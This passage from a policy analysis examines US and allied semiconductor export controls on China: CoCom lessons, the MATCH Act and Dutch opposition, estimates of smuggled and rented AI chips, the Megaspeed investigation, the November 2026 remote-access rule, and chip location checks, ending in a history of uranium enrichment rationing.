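Historians still disagree about how much CoCom achieved. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that it "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who was judging his own work as a former head of the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. In the 1980s the Pentagon calculated from leaked KGB documents that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade, which was a serious loss but still left a substantial lead.

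Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy explains most of that lead. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process, so much of the technology that spies obtained never spread beyond a few plants. This effect is hard to separate from CoCom's, because a country that is bad at copying also suffers more when it has to copy without the maker's help.

From this history they draw three lessons for chip controls:

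- The list of restricted goods grows over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect.
- The target obtains much of the technology anyway, and Chinese companies are far better than Soviet ones at putting it to use.
- Allies quarrelled even when conditions favoured cooperation, and conditions are worse today.

The record since 2022 already supports the first of these. The third rests mainly on differences in threat and trade. During the Cold War, Soviet armies were stationed in the middle of Europe, and the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade. China today poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands, and Lind and Mastanduno describe it as the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

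But suppliers of chipmaking equipment have a big advantage over CoCom. Companies in several countries could make a good milling machine, so Toshiba had reason to fear that refusing an order would hand it to a French competitor. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so when the Netherlands refuses to export one, ASML loses a sale but no other company gains it. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the United States and its allies dominate supply, but they treat this as common to both periods. Supply is much more concentrated now, at least for lithography.

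This concentration also makes secret cheating harder. A lithography machine is about the size of a bus and takes engineers months to install, and ASML reports its Chinese revenue to investors. In the game, k would be well under a year. Smugglers can still move chips and spare parts through transit countries, but a government could hardly hide a policy of selling whole machines.

Detection doesn't help when a partner openly refuses to restrict something. The Dutch and Japanese governments never promised to stop repairs in Chinese factories, so there is no secret violation to detect. Some equipment markets are also less concentrated than lithography. In etching and deposition, Tokyo Electron has American competitors, and Chinese toolmakers are catching up.

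### What the allies restrict

The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Since 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use light of a longer wavelength but can still print fine features if a factory exposes each layer several times. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit their sales only "under significant duress". Japan added 23 types of equipment to its licensing list in 2023, without naming China, and resisted an American request to restrict chemicals.

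South Korea and Taiwan matter more for memory and finished chips than for chipmaking equipment, and they have relied heavily on US law. By 2025 South Korea had passed no chip controls of its own aimed at China, though its companies sold fewer advanced chips there to comply with US rules. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its own export-control list in June 2025.

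| Supplier | Its own restrictions | Stake in China | Main gap with US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for extreme ultraviolet and advanced DUV machines | About 20 percent of ASML's revenue in 2026 | ASML can service machines in advanced Chinese factories |
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment, with no country named | Largest trading partner | Tokyo Electron can service machines in advanced Chinese factories |
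| South Korea | None of its own aimed at China, as of 2025 | Largest trading partner; Samsung and SK Hynix own factories there | Depends on companies obeying US law |
| Taiwan | Licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC | Largest trading partner; TSMC owns factories there | No rule covering goods made abroad |

None of the four has anything like the American foreign direct product rule, so none can follow its technology through several countries.

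Supplier countries also act at different times. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, whereas Washington has usually announced a rule first and then asked its allies to follow. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile ASML's DUV machines, among other things. Some former officials have therefore proposed a new CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal body would force governments to choose openly between Washington and Beijing, and some, such as South Korea, might decline to join. Their worry is reasonable, but an informal agreement to announce rules on the same day would solve much of the timing problem without forcing that choice.

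The main dispute is now over servicing. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. They keep engineers there full time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. According to ChinaTalk, this work can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. The US government has asked ASML to stop, but ASML's sales contracts include maintenance and software updates, so stopping would break them.

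American companies and their supporters in Congress regard this as unfair, because the companies gave up the business on the assumption that foreign competitors would soon have to do the same. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, presents the bill of that name as a way to close the gap.

### The MATCH Act

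The MATCH Act would give allied suppliers a deadline to copy American controls and would extend US jurisdiction over their machines if they missed it. Members introduced the bill in both chambers of Congress in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026).

The procedure is much the same in both versions. The Commerce and State Departments, joined by other agencies in the House version, would list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips and the equipment that China can't yet make well enough for itself. American diplomats would then ask each supplier country to stop selling that equipment to China, to stop supplying those factories, and to require licences for servicing them. At the deadline, officials would have to either certify that the country had complied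 or impose American controls on its exports.

The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would leave a type of tool uncontrolled if Chinese makers could meet 75 percent of demand in China and the other countries of concern with a product as good as the market leader's. Some tools would be covered from the start, including every DUV immersion machine, which prints through a film of water to get finer detail. A foreign machine would fall under US jurisdiction if it contained any American content or a chip designed with American software.

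| | House committee version | Senate version as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 60 days | 90 days |
| Longest possible wait | 300 days | 240 days |
| Servicing advanced Chinese factories | Licence required, with denial presumed | Licence required, with a policy of denial |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The two versions differ in ways that could matter, although ChinaTalk describes them as identical in substance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would expire in the early 2030s, whereas ChinaTalk expects the act to make the controls nearly permanent. The long deadlines would give Chinese factories five to ten months to order machines and spare parts. Both versions would require officials who want an extension to tell Congress what they have done to prevent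 stockpiling.

In game terms, the act would make punishment more automatic and detection faster. Officials would review the allies' controls every year. If an ally adopted matching rules, officials could lift the American ones, but they would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. In the House version, lax licensing would count as weakening, so a government could not avoid the American rules by passing a strict law and then approving every application.

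The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it. By early December, when Tim Scott accepted the three chip bills, negotiators had kept the 150-day deadline but softened the rules on servicing. Faisal reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than be banned outright from doing so.

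The earlier versions also required licences, but they instructed officials to refuse nearly every application. The compromise therefore matters most if it removes that instruction. BIS could then approve repairs case by case, as it has done with H200 sales, and the executive branch would regain much of the discretion that Congress was trying to limit.

### The allies' response

Dutch ministers have fought the bill since the spring. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) describes a second round of Cabinet-level talks in Washington in June. In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made the same point during talks in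 Beijing (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing*).

Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten has called the MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and plans to raise it with Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He has also announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

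Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's controls were effective and did not leak. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) carried these remarks. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, has an interest in showing the allies divided, but it was relaying a Politico report.

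IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. JPMorgan expects the controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10 percent, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. If China still provided a fifth of revenue by then, a loss of that size would be about half of ASML's Chinese business. JPMorgan made its estimate before it was known how strictly BIS would review servicing licences, so the loss could be much smaller.

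In the same report, a senior European official says that the White House, when challenged, described the bill as Congress's own initiative. That position may be convenient because, as ChinaTalk points out, the administration could tell both its allies and Beijing that Congress had left it no choice. ChinaTalk adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has praised an earlier law for giving him this excuse in talks with China.

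### Ways to keep members in

Washington can appeal to a common threat, pay its partners, promise them chips, or threaten them. The table shows how much each approach changes the supplier game when all four start from the same invented payoffs.

| Change | C | D | P | d needed if caught after one year | d needed if caught after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Selling also harms the seller's own security by 4 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
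| Payment or assured chips worth 4 a year | 14 | 20 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Penalty heavier by 4 a year | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Heavier penalty, but the member can leave and earn 8 | 10 | 16 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

A shared threat helps most to keep supplier countries together. If selling harmed the seller's own security by 6 or more, the seller would gain nothing by cheating and nobody would have to police it. But the United States can't make its partners feel threatened. Japan, which has a territorial dispute with China, comes closest to the American view. South Korea and Taiwan are also close to China, but they worry about provoking it and about economic retaliation.

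Promises and threats of equal size have the same effect in this game. A payment raises D as well as C, because a country that cheats keeps collecting it until its partners find out. The Senate bill calls for "positive incentives" but provides no money for them. It does make a concession to South Korea and Taiwan by exempting factories that their companies already own in China from the countrywide ban on equipment. The Biden administration made a similar concession when it gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to keep supplying their plants there. The Netherlands has no comparable factories to protect, so the bill requires more of it and offers it less in return.

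Washington would give up little by assuring supplier countries of access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule offered this to all four by putting them in its first tier. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it also gave up that reward, because other friendly countries no longer faced a cap either. The promise would be worth most during a shortage, but only if allies believed it. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models probably made them less likely to, and ChinaTalk counts it among allies' existing grievances.

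### When pressure works and when allies leave

Pressure on allies has worked before in the chip industry, and it does the least damage when they give way before any threat is carried out. The Dutch accepted limits on DUV sales in 2023 while American officials held extraterritorial controls in reserve. The Biden administration later told allies that it might use the harshest trade restrictions available if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology.

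It stops working if the partner has a good alternative, as in the last row of the table. If a company could redesign its products without American technology and earn 8 a year, no American penalty could push its earnings below 8. If Washington's demands then reduced the value of cooperating from 10 to 7, the company would earn more by leaving, however patient it was.

Satellite makers had an alternative to American parts. After the United States tightened its controls on satellite technology in the late 1990s, foreign companies began to design American parts out of their products. The American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute this fall to the controls, though demand for commercial satellites also changed a lot in those years.

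Chipmaking equipment would be much harder to redesign. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from its own subsidiary in California. It could reduce its dependence on American parts more quickly in DUV machines, because a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, makes lasers for them. But even a machine with no American parts would contain chips designed with American software, which would keep it under US jurisdiction. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore probably can't escape that jurisdiction for the next several years. Repeated threats from Washington give them a reason to start preparing, and once they needed few American parts, Washington would have much less power to enforce its jurisdiction over them.

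The heaviest penalties would also hurt the United States. TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips, so cutting ASML off from American technology would soon damage the industry that the controls are meant to protect. Fines and limits on particular parts are more believable threats.

Allied governments could also order their companies to disobey, as they did in 1982. ChinaTalk considers this less likely now because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, the bill threatens companies' profits rather than a country's energy supply, and both governments have tacitly accepted American jurisdiction over smuggled tools. These are good reasons, and the bill gives the allies another: adopting matching rules would let their own officials, rather than American ones, decide which sales ASML and Tokyo Electron may make. The Dutch and Japanese governments will therefore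 most likely protest but tighten their licensing before the deadline, then enforce it somewhat less strictly than Washington would like.

The risk of open defiance would grow if more EU governments decided that sovereignty was at stake, or if Congress kept adding demands. American chip policy also adds to the risk. Washington is asking the Dutch to give up income from repairing machines in China, although it has approved H200 sales there. CoCom had the same problem in the 1970s, when each American request for an exception encouraged other members to ask for their own.

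## Smuggling, transit countries and rented computing power

Even if every supplier country copied the American rules, Chinese companies could still obtain restricted computing power after the first sale. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chair, Tim Scott, describing the problem on 3 December as smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access to chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Smuggling has been illegal since the first controls, but much of the use of intermediaries and remote access was lawful until November 2026.

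### What was legal, and when

The licence requirement of October 2022 applied to shipments to China. BIS later extended it to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they take delivery. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company therefore could not buy H100s for its own data centre without a licence. But it could rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean company, because the owner kept the chips.

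The company that rented out the chips usually needed no licence either. The 2023 rules did not cover Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and officials never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have.

| Kind of leakage | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal diversion: someone ships controlled chips to China without a licence | Illegal | Illegal |
| Resale: a buyer in a third country sells the chips on to China | First sale often needed no licence; the resale did | First sale to five more countries also needs a licence, with an exemption for US-headquartered firms |
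| Remote rental: the chips stay abroad and a Chinese company uses them online | Widely treated as lawful | Needs a licence above a threshold |

The legal status of earlier rentals is now in dispute. In its November rule, BIS made claims about past deployments for Chinese customers that lawyers at Morrison Foerster call significant but contestable. If courts accept those claims, companies that followed the usual reading of the law could face penalties.

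### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys chips worth V and can resell them in China at a premium m, so that a successful shipment earns mV. If officials catch the shipment, the smuggler loses the chips and pays a fine F. With a chance p of being caught, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × mV − p × (V + F)

and smuggling stops paying when

p > m / (1 + m + F/V)

If smuggled chips sell at a 50 percent premium, and a smuggler who is caught loses the shipment and pays a fine of twice its value, the chance of being caught has to exceed about 14 percent for smuggling to lose money on average. With no fine, it has to exceed 33 percent.

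| Premium | No fine | Fine of 2V | Fine of 5V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 50 percent | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| 100 percent | 50% | 25% | 14% |

The formula assumes that officials seize the chips in transit. If they discover the shipment after the buyer has paid, the smuggler keeps the premium and risks only the fine, so the condition becomes p > mV/F. In the example, the chance of discovery then has to exceed 25 percent, and without a fine even certain discovery wouldn't deter the smuggler. Much the same is true of a shell company with no money, because it can't pay a fine. Prison deters individuals more than fines do, but only those whom American or allied police can arrest.

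In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) report that six investigations under the Trump administration have led to charges against seventeen defendants for allegedly smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". They add that penalties in export-control cases of all kinds have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, which should raise F. Both departments were being criticised for doing too little when they published these figures, and some of the defendants may not be convicted.

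The chance of being caught is hard to calculate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, worth about $20 billion at $30,000 each. If the "billions" of dollars' worth of chips in criminal charges means $2 billion to $5 billion, prosecutors have brought charges over 10 to 25 percent of the total. That share might deter a smuggler who would lose the chips if caught, but it is probably too low to deter one who would be caught only after delivering them.

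BIS also has few people to detect smuggling. In the 2025 fiscal year, it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to cover every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. As recently as 2023, one export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia.

### How many chips have leaked

Analysts have tried several ways to count smuggled chips. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and compared the listings with press reports. Epoch AI added up the missing chips reported in indictments and investigative journalism, then adjusted for undetected smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz at Epoch AI, compared the two countries' customs records. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts and company documents, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly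 sold in China*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the chips leaving factories with those that could be found in data centres outside China.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Engadget, on the *Financial Times* | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion of chips |
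| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025 | About $3 billion of chips through Malaysia |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips |

CNAS found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same chips, so CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

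Epoch AI's figures are better supported, because cases and reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The bottom of its range would be right only if almost no smuggling had escaped notice, which is unlikely. Epoch AI's proportions imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories. Smuggled chips would make up 19 percent of China's compute at the low end of the range and 57 percent at the high end.

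The trade statistics are harder to interpret. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Chinese figure is plausibly more complete, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but the importer may not be breaking Chinese law. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for 64,000 chips, or about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

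SemiAnalysis relies on a much bigger mismatch. China reports importing 75 times the value of servers from Taiwan that Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this gap is not evidence of smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

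Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point to the servers' price. In 2026 the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server. This is good evidence that many contained AI chips, though an average can't show how many. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, enough to buy about 220,000 chips at $400,000 a server.

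If each chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 220,000 chips use 0.44 gigawatts, well short of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on private sources that outsiders can't check. The number of chips is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, which allows only one kilowatt for each. At two kilowatts there would be 750,000, but chips that use that much power each do more than twice the work of an H100. Either way, the total computing power is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, which is plausible because the estimate covers most of an additional year.

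Rented chips add to all of these figures. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that estimate and Epoch AI's median are both right, Chinese companies rent roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents. The world's cloud companies could easily supply that many. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, customers can rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025.

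### Megaspeed

The Singapore company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that it also sent some of the chips to China. The rentals were widely considered legal at the time, so a warehouse of Nvidia chips used by Chinese customers was not a sign of wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. That same month, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case, and in November 2026 it still referred only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

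Shipments continued after Nvidia's block. In *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records. Nvidia says Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but 17,544 chips at about $45,000 each are hard to explain as repairs. Megaspeed may have bought them from another supplier.

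Bloomberg also found that the figure Nvidia gave officials for Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners was 50,000 chips too low. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators to check on the equipment, but two of them said they had none of Megaspeed's hardware.

Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive by early December, told senators that Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to support the claims of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). But some equipment was still in boxes, and when Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the staff look inside, Nvidia's general counsel stopped the shipments. Stopping them was sensible, but it means that Nvidia had a specific reason for concern in 2025.

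Huang insisted until recently that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). On 1 December he told House committees in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. By the end of an 11-hour interview, he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to the Democratic representative Gregory Meeks. This is compatible with his written statement about Megaspeed, since other companies may have diverted those chips. Gioino (2026) adds in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made.

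Nvidia's best defence is that the government never told it to stop supplying Megaspeed. BIS can notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it received no such letter about Megaspeed, and that when it asked whether it should cut the company off, officials said no. Scott has asked Commerce for a list of every such letter since January 2025. If Nvidia is right, BIS suspected a major buyer for a year or more without using the simplest tool it had. That would not fully excuse Nvidia, because deliberately avoiding the facts counts as a form of knowledge under US export law.

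Megaspeed says it takes the law seriously and cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). An honest census could settle whether chips are missing if investigators can compare it with complete sales records.

### The November 2026 rule

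The rule that took effect on 19 November brings rented computing power under the licensing system. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 state such as China. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. Commerce resisted the rule but can still approve rentals, because BIS will judge applications case by case.

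"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, a tenth of the total for a 10^26-operation training run. Any serious training project would therefore exceed the threshold.

The limit is less strict for companies that only want to run finished models. It applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them. Training requires thousands of chips in constant communication, but copies of a finished model can answer users from separate sites. A Chinese company could therefore rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected data centres and stay within the rule. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be major subjects of the public comments, which are due by 19 January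 2027.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people in online shops and on social media. Several of China's largest technology companies depend on such systems. The same chips can train a language model, so a data centre operator would have to know what its customer is running to tell whether the exemption applies.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Bureau of Industry and Security officials consider diversion unusually likely. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if their suppliers report the shipments, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says they must do monthly. An American cloud company still needs the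 remote-access licence if it rents a large cluster in Malaysia to a Chinese customer.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against operators that want to expand, and weaker against those that plan to use their present chips until they wear out.

BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from their countries, impose new licence requirements on chips, downgrade their status under US export law, or put the companies involved on the Entity List. These are heavy penalties for countries whose main offence may be weak record-keeping, and they give small states a reason to cooperate that they lacked under the earlier rules.

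### Early effects and Malaysia's response

Companies and investors reacted before BIS had punished anyone. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues relay these reports and add that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused related loans. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell as much as 19 percent in a day.

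Some of this will fade once BIS starts issuing licences and suppliers learn what it will accept. The banks' reaction could last longer. A data centre costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes years to pay off, so lenders will avoid projects whose tenants might have to leave after 90 days.

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply with the US rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was investigating alleged re-exports and would notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had formally explained them.

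Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules properly without knowing who was importing the chips. He has asked the United States for the names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The request is reasonable because Malaysian customs officers see only boxes of servers, while Nvidia and its partners know their direct customers and BIS will now receive licence applications and monthly reports.

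Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepts that Washington may restrict where American companies in Malaysia send their chips, but he refuses to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He was speaking mainly about production, which the new licences for data centres do not cover, so it is unclear from his answer how far Malaysia would help to remove Chinese tenants from data centres that Malaysian companies own.

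Singapore helped American agents inspect Megaspeed in 2025, and its authorities detained Alice Huang that summer. Transit countries have so far cooperated better than their reputation in Washington suggests, though they have not yet had to give up much business to do so.

### Checking where a chip is

Governments could learn much more if chips could help prove their location. In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away.

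A slow reply proves much less, because networks are often congested. A chip that never replies may be in China, broken or still in its box. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and replies from another device. Inspectors would therefore use the method to decide which sites to visit, and could visit far fewer. In the Megaspeed case, they could have started with the serial numbers of chips that had never replied.

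The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Sellers would also have to report suspected diversion to BIS. Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026. Chips already in use would need a software update to support the check, and an owner who had smuggled them would not install it.

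In the deterrence formula, location checks raise the chance of being caught and lead to earlier discovery, perhaps early enough for the seller to stop the next delivery. States could use the same method to verify each other's chips under a safety agreement. But location checks can't identify who is using a chip over the internet, so controls on rentals would still depend on data centres checking their customers.

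### Whether closing one route opens another

Buyers have adapted to each control so far. After the 2023 rules restricted sales to the Gulf, Southeast Asia became the main concern. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report from the Washington research group C4ADS, traces chips to China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities, using Chinese government records and trade data. The billion dollars of chips that the *Financial Times* counted arrived in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in 2025. But without a figure for the previous three months, nobody can say how much of that trade the new restrictions caused.

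The November rule leaves some obvious routes open. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips. If they are right, requiring a licence for shipments to Malaysia will miss most of the diversion.

Displacement is rarely complete, though, because the remaining routes are slower, riskier or more expensive. If the rule ended all 400,000 H100-equivalents of rentals and Chinese companies replaced half of them by other means, they would lose about 9 percent of their compute. With the 20-point growth gap from the earlier calculation, the United States would then have about half a year more before its margin ran out.

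The rule could also work faster than any campaign against smuggling, because a Chinese company loses access to rented chips on the day its contract ends. Better enforcement against smuggling only reduces future arrivals, since chips already smuggled into China stay there until they wear out. For the same reason, if a company replaces a rented cluster with a smuggled one, Washington can no longer cut off that computing power.

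The outcome will depend on how consistently BIS applies the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) contrasts robust enforcement with a transactional approach, in which Washington trades controls for concessions from Beijing, and considers a path between the two more likely. A half-enforced rule could encourage smuggling, because customers who lose their rentals will pay more for smuggled chips. If the premium rises from 50 to 100 percent, BIS would have to catch 25 percent of shipments, rather than 14 percent, to deter smugglers.

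## How earlier buyers replaced technology that was rationed

Smuggled and rented chips still come from factories that Washington can influence. Good Chinese chips would end that dependence, but nobody knows how soon China can make enough of them. Earlier buyers faced a similar problem with enriched uranium, satellites, rare-earth metals and jet engines. Some replaced the restricted supply within a decade, while others took more than thirty years.

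### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and most power reactors need fuel with about 3 percent. In the early 1970s almost every reactor owner outside the communist bloc relied on three American plants to raise the concentration. The plants, which the US government had built to make weapons, pumped uranium gas through porous walls up to 1,500 times. The uranium-235 was slightly lighter and passed through faster, so its concentration gradually rose.

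Washington sold uranium enrichment at cost. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explain that the government wanted control more than profit. As the supplier, it could set conditions on what foreign buyers did with the fuel afterwards, including whether they extracted plutonium that could be used in a bomb.

Until the end of 1972, customers could order fuel as their reactors needed it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, then began to demand firm orders eight years before a reactor's first fuel delivery, with heavy penalties for cancelling. Utilities rushed to sign. According to Neff and Jacoby's *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (1979), the Commission could offer only conditional contracts for 44,000 megawatts of reactors, mostly foreign. GAO's *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and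 Domestic Nuclear Reactors* records that in June 1974, while capacity was running out, the Commission also signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran to honour recent presidential promises. From that summer, it accepted no new orders for four years.

The shortage came mainly from the contracts utilities had signed, not from their actual need for fuel. William Voigt, who ran the Energy Department's enrichment business, told a 1979 hearing that the US government had stopped taking contracts at 323,000 megawatts of reactors, the most its plants could supply after planned improvements (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters*, 1979). He agreed that customers clearly could not have taken the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. Utilities later delayed or cancelled many of the reactors. In 1983 the department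 planned to produce only 9.8 million separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment), though its plants could make 27.3 million.

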